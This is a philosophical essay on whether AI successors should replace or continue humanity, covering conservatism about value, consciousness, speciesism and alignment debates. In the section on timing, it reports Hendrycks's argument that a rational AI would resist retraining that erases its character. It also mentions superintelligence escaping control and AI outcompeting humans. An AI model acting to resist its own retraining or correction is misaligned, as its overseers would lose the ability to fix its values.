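Danaher wants later generations to share our values, but it isn't obvious that they must. In "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", a comment on Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin distinguishes keeping the things we value from keeping the practice of valuing things for reasons. We can test which matters by imagining different successors.

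Suppose AI successors are *heirs*, who share our values and still sing Schubert, argue about justice and visit graves. The things we value and the practice of valuing would continue, so most of what Scheffler fears in an infertile world wouldn't happen. A person who loves humanity itself would still lose it, but she would have much less to regret besides that.

Now suppose they are *strangers*, who value other things for reasons we could understand. They let the orchestras disband and have no interest in novels. They spend years composing patterns in magnetic fields, and can explain to a patient human why one pattern is graceful and another is clumsy. Many people would find this disappointing, but far less bleak than an empty planet.

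We should probably expect something similar from human descendants. A twelfth-century monk would be dismayed to learn how few people now pray through the night, though he might come to understand why we build children's hospitals. If we can tolerate that much change in our descendants, it is hard to see why we shouldn't tolerate it in machines. One possible answer is that human generations usually arrive at new values by arguing about the old ones. The monk's successors knew what he believed and had reasons for moving away from it. AI successors whose designers gave them new values from the start would have no such connection with us.

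Finally, suppose the successors are *curators*, which feel nothing and value nothing. They keep every painting at the right humidity for a million years, and nobody ever looks at one. On Scheffler's account, valuing something involves being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, so the curators don't value the paintings they preserve. Cohen could say that this is still better than letting the paintings burn, since they have value whether or not anyone enjoys them. But most people would surely prefer the strangers to the curators, because the strangers at least care about something, even though they neglect our paintings. This suggests that the practice of valuing matters more to us than the survival of most of the particular things we value.

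The strangers therefore pose a harder problem for a conservative than the curators do. If we mainly want *someone* to keep caring about things for good reasons, the successors in the handover do that, so the case for keeping humans has to rest on love of humanity or on humanity's own value.

### Successors as insurance against extinction

Some philosophers would accept successors that feel nothing, but only as a last resort. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) imagine that climate change or an incurable virus is about to make human extinction unavoidable, but slowly enough for people to prepare. They suggest building humanoid robots to inherit what is best in us. Some would imitate particular people, as the robot Klara learns to imitate a sick girl in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Each of these would receive a person's main character traits, and their memories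 as stories, images and sounds. Other robots would have a typical human psychology without being copies of anyone.

Lavazza and Vilaça would prefer conscious successors but doubt that we could build them in time. They accept that robots without consciousness would preserve only part of the value of a human world. Such robots could still add to knowledge and treat one another well, even without moral motives. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms until there were conscious beings again. Lavazza and Vilaça conclude that these robots would have an "intermediate" value, more than a tool's but less than a sentient being's.

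Most of that value seems to come from the chance of restarting life. A seed vault is worth maintaining because someone may one day plant the seeds. If nobody ever could, there would be little reason to maintain it.

The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether value could emerge from creating AI successors, and whether beings with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. In their reply, Lavazza and Vilaça cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly chosen people from many countries on tests of trust, fairness and cooperation, and had a similar personality profile. They infer that it is uncertain whether the successors would be categorically different. The study is weak evidence for this, because a system can make the choices a trusting person would make without trusting anyone.

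Glannon also raised the "freedom to fall", the worry that beings designed to choose rightly might not be superior to humans, who are free to choose wrongly. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the successors they describe would need some freedom in order to cope with an unpredictable environment. These successors would begin without some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies, but might still build a bad society.

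Someone would have to decide which human traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that people could agree in time, and would leave the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic vote to rely on it. They suggest training the algorithm on general characteristics such as non-violence and concern for others, but people who disagreed about which traits to pass on could disagree just as much about that training. Lavazza and Vilaça concede to Glannon that no neutral standpoint could settle the matter.

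### Whether successors must be conscious

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, describes the proposal as a kind of insurance policy. He worries that it accepts extinction too readily, when the same effort might be better spent on preventing it. He also doubts that it would help if AI caused the extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might stop a superintelligence that had escaped human control, but Erler replies that such a network could presumably have saved humanity as well.

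Erler's main objection concerns consciousness. He grants that, on some theories of personal identity, a person could survive as an unconscious machine with the right memories, beliefs and desires. But he asks how many of us would choose to live longer if we spent the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of everything we did. We might become brilliant pianists or finish an ambitious novel, but nobody would consciously hear the music or read the book. He thinks few people would want this, and he is surely right. He also doubts that a world would have much value if unconscious systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, kept advancing science and the arts with nobody there to notice.

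Erler suggests reinterpreting the proposal as an argument for developing conscious AI. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that we can try to prevent extinction and prepare for it at the same time. They agree that a perfectly obedient "zombie" AI would not preserve the value that human beings have. They place their hopes in successors that could create new conscious life, or in hybrids of computers and brain organoids (small lab-grown models of the brain). This concedes much of Erler's point, because most of the value again lies in consciousness.

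Even if the insurance is worth having, it gives us no reason to accept the handover, just as insuring a house against fire gives the owner no reason to burn it down. Humanity could carry on without the handover, and Lavazza and Vilaça say explicitly that they don't want to hasten our extinction.

The heirs and the curators might be hard to tell apart in practice. But we also have to infer other people's consciousness from their behavior, so Danaher thinks the possibility of unfeeling machines should worry us no more than the possibility that all future humans will be unfeeling.

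But we have more evidence that other humans are conscious than their behaviour, since they have brains like ours and came into existence in the same way. A machine that has learned to imitate people might behave like them whether or not it felt anything. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test by Schneider and Turner that looks for signs of consciousness by asking a machine about reincarnation, out-of-body experiences, swapping bodies and similar ideas. They expect that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training had been restricted. That is a reason to distrust the test, since these models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, including writing about these ideas.

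### Changes that conserve

A conservative doesn't have to oppose every change to humanity. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* quotes Cohen's wish that All Souls College should remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". The paper applies this to human beings and argues that some enhancements would help conserve what is valuable about them. For example, a drug that prevented the normal decline of memory and hearing would conserve a person much as replacing worn stonework conserves a building.

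The paper also describes a hypothetical married couple, Charles and Charlotte. Charles is pathologically envious, therapy hasn't helped, and the marriage is in trouble, so he takes a drug that reduces envy. Cohen suspected that envy was one of the traits that together make human beings worth cherishing. But Charles is giving up some of his own envy to keep his marriage, which is also an existing thing of value, and he isn't trying to rid humanity of envy.

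Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu use this example to distinguish improving something from replacing it. Charlotte would be disloyal to Charles if she left him for a less envious man, but she can help him become less envious because she loves him. They accept that there are limits, since it would be strange to love someone and ardently wish they were completely different. The same distinction could apply to a whole species. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have argued that people may need moral enhancement to reduce the risk that a small group will destroy humanity. If they are right, a conservative might have to change human nature to preserve humanity.

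The handover looks much more like leaving Charles than like helping him. A successionist could reply that humanity is what improves, and that the successors are its new members. Whether this reply works depends on which changes humanity could survive.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu's test is whether a change is "organic", meaning that it maintains continuity of form and function, with most weight given to the features that matter most to the thing's identity. All Souls stayed the same college when its fellows went from quills to typewriters and then to computers, but it might not stay the same if it turned its chapel into a gym. An organic change needn't be slow, but a quick change to something's core features may be enough to break the connection with the past.

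A slow change can still fail the test. Cohen's man gradually replaces his flesh with artificial parts, and Cohen still finds this ghastly. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu tentatively suggest that conservatives have some reason to prefer enhancements without synthetic substitutes, such as a pill that adjusts chemicals already in the brain. That reason would count against any handover to machines, however slow. But it is unclear why the material should matter so much, since old colleges also took on new materials when they installed plumbing.

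### A slow handover

In the original handover, the last human generation has no children, so everything passes to the successors within a single lifetime. In a slower version, the handover takes a thousand years. The artificial share of the population rises by one percentage point every decade, too slowly for any decade to feel like an ending. Artificial children grow up in human families and go to school with human children.

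All Souls College loses all of its fellows every few decades and survives, partly because the existing fellows elect new ones and teach them its customs. If they elected one artificial fellow, who learned the customs like everyone else, few people would say that the college had ended. It isn't obvious that electing the hundredth would end it. In Cohen's loose sense of identity, humanity might also survive a slow handover to AI. The species *Homo sapiens* would not, so a slower handover wouldn't address the concern of someone who values the species itself.

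But a series of small changes can also destroy something without anyone noticing. In Nebel's example, All Souls College becomes a Christian rock record label. The fellows could reach the same result over a century by always electing someone slightly keener on recording than the last person. Each generation of fellows would approve of the next, but the college would be gone. So each generation's approval isn't enough to prevent the loss. Gradual change helps because it gives newcomers time to learn from the people already there, and gives those people time to notice what is happening and stop it.

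It may also matter who decides what the successors will value. Parents try to influence their children, but the children argue back, and nobody settles in advance what the next generation will care about. Suppose a company fixed the values of everyone created after 2100, and happened to copy ours exactly. We might hesitate to call this a continuation of human values, just as we wouldn't call a perfect forgery a Vermeer. If the successors instead grew up with us, inherited our values and could then question them, their values might change a great deal and still be continuous with ours.

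Biological descent seems less important for continuing a way of life. Adopted children carry on their families' names and traditions. Danaher also observes that many parents now have children through fertility treatment and crude forms of genetic selection, and nobody denies that these children are their offspring. If deliberate creation doesn't break continuity in these cases, it needn't do so for machines. But these cases give Danaher only partial support, because adopted and selected children are as human as their parents. They show that a family can continue without a genetic link or an unplanned birth, but they don't show that humanity can continue without humans.

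### Keeping values or idealising them

The successors in the handover have somewhat better values than ours, so they don't continue human values unchanged. AI researchers face a similar question about machines that would live alongside humans. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and had grown up more together.

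A researcher posting as Davidmanheim and a co-author criticise this kind of idealisation in *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment* (2025). They use "conservative" to mean roughly someone who wants to keep social rules as they are, which is closer to the political sense than to Cohen's. They argue that human values conflict, and that living with these conflicts is part of what gives life meaning. An AI designed to remove every disagreement and frustration might, for example, never tell a teenager no and offer them endless virtual challenges that feel meaningful. They propose that AI should instead help communities keep their institutions and norms and manage their disputes.

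The post's comparison with parents is more subtle than Sutton's or Moravec's. Parents want their children to share their religion, their manners and even their football team, and seldom get everything they want. In the post's account, good parents succeed by judiciously letting their own ideals change as they pass them on, rather than by producing copies of themselves. This could describe the slow handover, though the hope expressed in the post is for a future that suits humanity as it exists today.

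Several readers objected. One replied that extrapolated volition only predicts that many disagreements would disappear with more thought, and that if disagreements remain, it is meant to act on whatever people still agree about. The same reader complained that if resolving conflicts efficiently destroys human values, then democracy, markets and mediation must destroy them too. The post's author answered that he doesn't think conflict is good in itself, but he worries about solutions that bypass people instead of letting them work out their disagreements themselves.

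This narrower worry is more convincing, and it fits the idea that we should preserve valuing as well as what we value. Valuing things for reasons includes arguing about them and sometimes changing one's mind. An AI that calculated where all our arguments would end and acted on the answer might be right, but we would no longer be doing the arguing. The worry wouldn't apply to successors who disagreed among themselves and revised their values over time, because they would continue this practice even if they no longer shared many of our conclusions.

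Other critics thought the post left out how AI would change society. One argued that communities that kept their old norms would lose out economically to those that adapted. The critic conceded that this might not happen if highly capable AI didn't arrive soon, if it arrived very slowly and under careful regulation, or if a single all-powerful authority protected the old norms. The author agreed that AI development is currently heading towards a future that preserves no human values, but said they were asking what to aim for, not claiming that it was achievable.

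Another critic pointed out that people tolerate one another's values partly because nobody can thrive alone, and that a sufficiently capable AI might not need anyone else. This is a serious problem for the slow handover, whose main advantage was that humans could stop it if they disliked how it was going. The successors might no longer need human cooperation long before the thousand years were over.

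## How strong the reasons are, and whether they are a prejudice

If AI successors would replace humanity instead of continuing it, a conservative has a reason to decline the handover, but the reason might be weak. Cohen doesn't say how strong it is. Quigley limits his definition of conservatism to cases where destroying a valuable thing would let us create a "(somewhat)" more valuable one. Neither settles what to do if the successors' future would be enormously better.

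### When the gain is astronomical

Suppose that a human life scores 100, a successor's life scores 105, and the future will contain *n* lives whoever inherits it. The handover then gains 5*n*. A conservative whose bias has a fixed margin of a trillion units will accept the handover only if *n* is above 200 billion. Demographers think that over 100 billion people have already been born, so 200 billion future lives is plausible. A larger fixed margin would also be exceeded, but at a larger *n*.

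A proportional margin does better. If it is one fifth of the value of the human future, it comes to 20*n*, and a gain of 5*n* will never exceed it. But, as Shiller points out, the successors may also be more numerous. Let there be *r* successors for every human who would have lived, and let the margin be *k* times the value of the human future. The rule then tells us to replace humanity when:

105*r* > 100(1 + *k*)

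If *k* is one fifth, humanity loses its protection once the successors outnumber the humans by about 15 per cent. If *k* is 1,000, humanity loses it once there are about 950 successors for each human. If the successors reached the 10^58 that some longtermists estimate, while humans stayed on Earth and had a trillion descendants, *r* would be 10^46, and *k* would have to be about as large to protect humanity. A conservative who chose a number like that would in effect refuse any offer, which was not Cohen's view.

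Leaving humans a small corner of the universe doesn't solve the problem for anyone who ranks outcomes by their totals. If 10^58 lives were spread evenly over 10^22 stars, the Sun's share would be 10^36. That is a tiny fraction of the total, but still a trillion trillion times as many lives as humanity's trillion.

However, totals this large would outweigh other reasons too. They would justify killing all eight billion people now alive if that were the only way to free the solar system for the successors. Shiller rules out killing, and most successionists presumably would too. If they would still rule it out with 10^36 happy lives at stake, they already accept one reason that large totals don't outweigh, so they can't dismiss the conservative's reason merely because large totals don't outweigh it either.

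### Hendrycks's weighted sum

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks keeps the arithmetic but changes what goes into it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, warns that if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to keep happy than humans, utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, will tell us to replace ourselves. He proposes that agents should instead weight each being's wellbeing by its connection to their own "pattern", which includes their memories, values and relationships:

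*S* = Σ *c*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the wellbeing of being *i*, and *c*ᵢ is how much of the pattern that being carries, on a scale from 0 to 1. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets *c* at 1 for everyone.

Communities have patterns too, made up of things like laws, civic memory and local history. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that turns electricity into euphoria far more intense than any human can feel. If only total wellbeing matters, perhaps the mayor should. Hendrycks thinks the sale would betray the community the mayor is in office to protect.

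He measures connection with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that splits the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who carries it. If a trillion newcomers all know the same human songs, they share the credit for those songs, so their combined contribution is limited no matter how many of them there are.

Hendrycks also argues that adding such newcomers would make things worse, but his proof assumes that they are barely happy and so take credit away from people with better lives. The successors in the handover have slightly better lives than humans, so by the same formula, adding them alongside us would be a slight improvement.

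The comparison changes if the successors replace us. If everyone in each future lives equally well and humans carry the whole pattern, humanity scores 1 × 100. Successors who carry a share *s* of the pattern between them score 105*s*, which is higher only if *s* is above about 95 per cent. If they carried a quarter of the pattern, they would need lives four times as good as ours to match humanity's score. The number of successors does not affect the result, which is what the conservative needed.

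But future humans won't carry the whole pattern either. Hendrycks says the connection fades as information passes from one generation to the next. If our descendants in a thousand years carry 30 per cent of today's pattern, and carefully taught AI successors carry 40 per cent, the formula favours the successors.

The number of humans also stops mattering, which is harder to accept. If everyone in a city carries the same culture and lives equally well, a city of ten million scores no higher than a city of one million. Someone who adds nothing distinctive to the community counts for very little. Hendrycks says that his basic view doesn't require this penalty for redundancy, but without it the newcomers' contribution has no ceiling. Many people would rather look for another reply to the swamping problem than accept that a person matters less for being ordinary.

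### Whether attachment has an exchange rate

Perhaps it was a mistake to give the conservative a margin at all. If a widow turns down a thousand pounds for her wedding ring and the buyer comes back with ten thousand, and then a million, she may think he hasn't understood her. Yet she might sell it the same afternoon for a thousand pounds if her grandson needed an operation. Her attachment can give way, but only to some kinds of consideration.

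A conservative can treat humanity in the same way. If keeping humanity meant that billions of existing creatures would suffer terribly, she could agree to give it up. If it only means that distant galaxies will contain fewer happy beings, her refusal makes nobody who ever exists worse off. Adding zeros to the number of possible successors is then like the buyer adding zeros.

This seems to me the conservative's best reply, but it weakens a common argument for preventing human extinction, which appeals to the trillions of happy people who would otherwise never live. If the possible happiness of trillions of successors isn't a reason to replace humanity, the possible happiness of trillions of humans isn't much of a reason to preserve it. The conservative then has to rely on our attachments and on the value of humanity itself.

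### Before and after the successors exist

Conscious AI systems could have an agent-relative reason to continue existing, as humans do. Hendrycks argues that a rational AI would welcome an upgrade that preserved its memories and character but resist one that erased them. If humans may decline to become something better because they would no longer be themselves, it is hard to see why an AI couldn't give its developers the same reason.

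Cohen's argument from particular value also applies to artificial minds, so developers who accept it would have some reason not to retrain a valuable AI system just to make its values somewhat better. That reason could easily be outweighed, for instance if the system's current values made it dangerous.

The argument's conclusion therefore depends on when we apply it. Before anyone builds the successors, it supports preserving humanity, and no successor exists who could complain. Suppose that a century later ten billion successors live alongside ten billion humans. The argument now supports preserving both kinds, so it counts against completing the handover and also against reversing it.

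The right answer changes with the date, which may seem suspicious, but the same is true of ordinary decisions. A couple may decide against a third child because they like their family as it is, but if one is born anyway, they can't give her away for the same reason. A conservative who wants the future to be wholly human should likewise object before the successors exist. In a slow handover, she has less to object to in the early decades, when artificial children join a flourishing human population, than in the last decade, when the remaining humans stop having children.

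Critics object that if each group may defend its own values without justifying them to anyone else, might makes right. The successors could claim the whole universe on the same grounds, and if they were stronger they would get it. But having a reason to want something doesn't make every way of getting it permissible. For example, two mothers can each be right to want the last place at a good school for her own son, but neither may forge the other's application.

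The critics also point out that humanity could lose its place without anyone breaking such rules. Researchers might build AI because they want to, and the AI systems might then buy up land and energy at the market price. A purely agent-relative reason gives those systems no cause to leave room for humans. That would take a reason that applies to them too, such as the particular value of humanity.

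### The charge of speciesism

Page's charge against Musk can be put more strongly than Page put it. A member of an all-white golf club in 1955 might say that he doesn't think black people are inferior, but that he loves the club as it is and would rather keep it than have a somewhat better one with different people in it. He could borrow most of his speech from Cohen, including the phrase "they are us", and he would still be defending racial exclusion. If a machine can hope and suffer as we do, why would the same argument be any better when we make it about humanity?

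Cohen would answer that justice overrides the bias, but that helps only if preferring humans isn't unjust, which the critic disputes. A better answer is that keeping something going is different from keeping others out. Welsh-speaking parents who raise their children in Welsh wrong nobody, even if English would be more useful to the children. A Welsh-speaking town that refused to let English speakers vote would wrong them. Humans who decline the handover and go on having children are more like the parents. If conscious machines already lived among us and we denied them a vote because of what they were made of, we would be more like the town, and the charge of prejudice would be fair.

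### Williams and the human prejudice

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that loyalty to humanity needs less defending than this. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016) discusses in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe. He argues that human beings matter more *to us*, and that we needn't believe they matter more absolutely.

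Critics of speciesism usually want us to care about persons instead, meaning beings with capacities such as rationality or self-consciousness, whatever their species. Williams asks why those capacities should matter. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason, since we value that too. Anyone who says instead that the capacities are simply better must think that they are "being cheered on by the universe".

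A set of university course notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out a third option for the critics, who can judge from a human point of view that humans are *not* more important. Savulescu similarly replies that we can appeal to the badness of suffering without believing in any cosmic order. They seem right. Williams shows that love of humanity needn't rest on a mistake about the universe, but concern for all persons needn't either.

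Williams also sees a difference between racism and our attitude to humanity. We treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support, while racists tend either to discriminate without thinking or to offer bogus justifications about intelligence. Savulescu answers that this is an accident of history, since a racist could treat "he's white" as a basic reason too. Grau thinks this misses the point, because Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work and admitted that the difference didn't prove that favoring humans isn't a prejudice.

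In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest that we have never had to justify favouring humans because, as far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that humans come first. Nobody disadvantaged by that claim has been able to ask for a justification. Williams noted that animals, unlike oppressed people, will never come to speak for themselves. Conscious AI successors could, which makes his defence of favouring humans weaker against them than against advocates for animals.

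### Which side are you on?

Williams imagines aliens who are wiser and better than us, and who conclude that the universe would improve without our prejudices, or without us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the one question he thinks is left to ask: "Which side are you on?" Williams suspects that people who care only about personhood would have to join the aliens, because they could never be sure that their wish to resist wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He compares the resisters to an ethnic group defending its identity against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. He knew that such loyalties had caused much violence, but did not think this discredited all of them.

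The utilitarian Peter Singer accepts the challenge. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no way to prevent much greater injustice and misery except by removing our species. But if that were so, he thinks we should say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." His answer only covers a case where humanity's survival would cause terrible harm, whereas in the handover nobody will suffer if humans vote no.

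Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resisting the aliens. Grau objects that Williams was asking whether an impartial *morality* could justify resistance. In any case, self-interest gives the voters in the handover little reason to resist, because they will live full lives either way. Savulescu also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

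Savulescu grants that if moral status depends on personhood and comes in degrees, smarter people have a stronger right to live. A successionist who accuses conservatives of prejudice should be uneasy about ranking people this way. The successionist can avoid the ranking by holding that all persons have equal status, but then the successors' superior abilities don't give them a stronger claim to the future than we have.

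In Savulescu's most effective example, we discover that half the people around us are made of silicon. Most of us wouldn't care, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biological idea of a species, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human in the everyday sense. If Grau is right, AI successors who had grown up among us might also count as human in the sense that matters to Williams, and loyalty to humanity would then include loyalty to them.

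### Partiality based on a shared history

Savulescu rejects Williams's defence, but he, Pugh and Kahane offer another. They change Williams's example of rushing to save human beings from a burning building. If we knew that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious, we would feel much less urgency, so it seems that in the original example we were responding mainly to the fact that they were persons. But they think we may still favour human persons over other persons because of our relationship with them.

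Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu take their account of partiality from Hurka, who thinks it depends on a shared history and the good that history has produced. A man has no reason to be partial to an exact replica of his wife, because he has no history with the replica. A former SS soldier has a history with his old comrades, but it was evil, so it gives him no reason to favour them. Pugh and his colleagues think it plausible that the good humans have produced together, including language, science and art, outweighs the bad.

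This helps with the golf club. Part of what only its members share is a history of excluding outsiders, and it would be strange to count that among the goods that justify loyalty. It helps less against AI successors who have worked beside us for centuries, since they would share our history too.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also say more than Cohen about how much weight partiality has. Considerations of personhood come first, and partiality may break a tie, as when we can save either a human or a friendly alien from a fire. They think partiality can sometimes do more, so that we might save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point", though they don't specify that point.

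Even a weak reason to keep human values might be enough to justify refusing a handover to AI successors. Nobody is harmed by being left uncreated, so the stronger reasons that protect persons hardly apply to a choice about which beings to create. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu accept that partiality could justify refusing, in such a choice, to replace humans with superior "post-humans", even if replacement would clearly be better from an impartial point of view. A successionist can resist this only by claiming, as Shiller does, that we have a weighty reason to create the best lives we can.

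### The dispute over delaying AI

The charge of speciesism also arises in the debate over how fast to develop AI. Many effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, want to delay powerful AI because it might destroy humanity and with it an astronomical amount of future happiness. One argument from within the movement is that this reasoning works for asteroids but not for AI, because an asteroid would leave nothing behind, whereas AI systems that took over might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. If AI is delayed, people now alive may also die waiting for medicines it could have discovered. The conclusion of the argument is that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarians aren't entitled to.

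Someone who counts only wellbeing needs to explain why an AI civilisation would contain less of it. The argument assumes that, for all we know, such a civilisation is as likely to be better than ours as worse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They oppose building superintelligence now because they expect it to produce a future that is bad for nearly everyone, alien minds included. They argue that the superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it probably wouldn't want a universe full of other flourishing minds and could use its power to stop them from arising. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance,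 because people who want a varied future can't hand it to a mind that would make everything the same.

This is a good answer to the charge of speciesism if their prediction is right. But it isn't a conservative answer, and it gives no reason to decline a handover to many conscious individuals with good values. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humanity will eventually build minds that surpass it, and that humans or their descendants will live alongside them.

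They also call a future locked forever into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian". A conservative can agree, because preserving something can require letting it change, as preserving English in 1400 would have required allowing new words.

### What the rights of living people leave undecided

Most people who hear that AI might replace humanity imagine it killing them, and they can object to that without Cohen's argument. Astral Codex Ten asks whether it would be racist for a Native American to object to English colonists wiping out her people, and finds that a very strange use of the word. She has a right to live, however the two civilisations compare. The essay adds that if aliens want to kill us, they are not as superior as they think. Speaking of Research similarly argues that a truly moral alien civilisation would leave us alone rather than experiment on us.

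Rights of this kind protect individuals whether or not humanity is worth preserving. They would protect the last ten members of a species that nobody would miss. They also rule out driving people from their homes. A person can insist on these rights without being a conservative about value.

The conservative reason can still count against the handover even though the handover respects all of these rights. A person can waive her right to a house by selling it, but she can't waive the reason to preserve a fine medieval house, because that reason was never only hers. Similarly, if humanity has particular value, a handover with unanimous consent would wrong nobody but might still be a bad decision.

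The conservative reason also applies to slower displacement. Suppose that rich newcomers buy every cottage in a fishing village at a generous price. Nobody has stolen anything, and each seller is better off, but after twenty years the fishing community is gone. The newcomers owe the sellers nothing more, but someone who thought the village worth keeping would still want to protect it, perhaps with a rule that reserved some cottages for people who fish. If AI systems could outbid humans for land and energy, a conservative might want to reserve some of both for human communities, even if the AI systems would pay for everything they took.

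### Cruel and unjust values

Conservatism gives no support to slavery, public executions or the subjection of women, though people have valued all three, because it covers only what is valuable, and Cohen lets justice override it anyway. He did want to keep some of our bad features as part of the whole. But while envy mostly torments the person who feels it, cruelty needs a victim, and an argument for cherishing people with their faults doesn't oblige their victims to put up with those faults.

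Injustices we haven't yet recognised are a harder case. Suppose the successors' values are better than ours mainly because we farm animals in terrible conditions and they never would. A conservative can't defend factory farming on the grounds that it is human and already exists. But a bad practice is a reason to change the practice, and a reason to replace the people only if they can't or won't change.

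Suppose every possible human future contained factory farms. If these farms are an injustice to the animals, then by Cohen's own rule justice would override the reason to keep humanity. Singer's imagined case, in which humanity has to go because its survival causes so much misery, would then be less far-fetched. But people willing to vote for their own extinction for the animals' sake could presumably vote to stop farming them instead, which would be a much smaller sacrifice.
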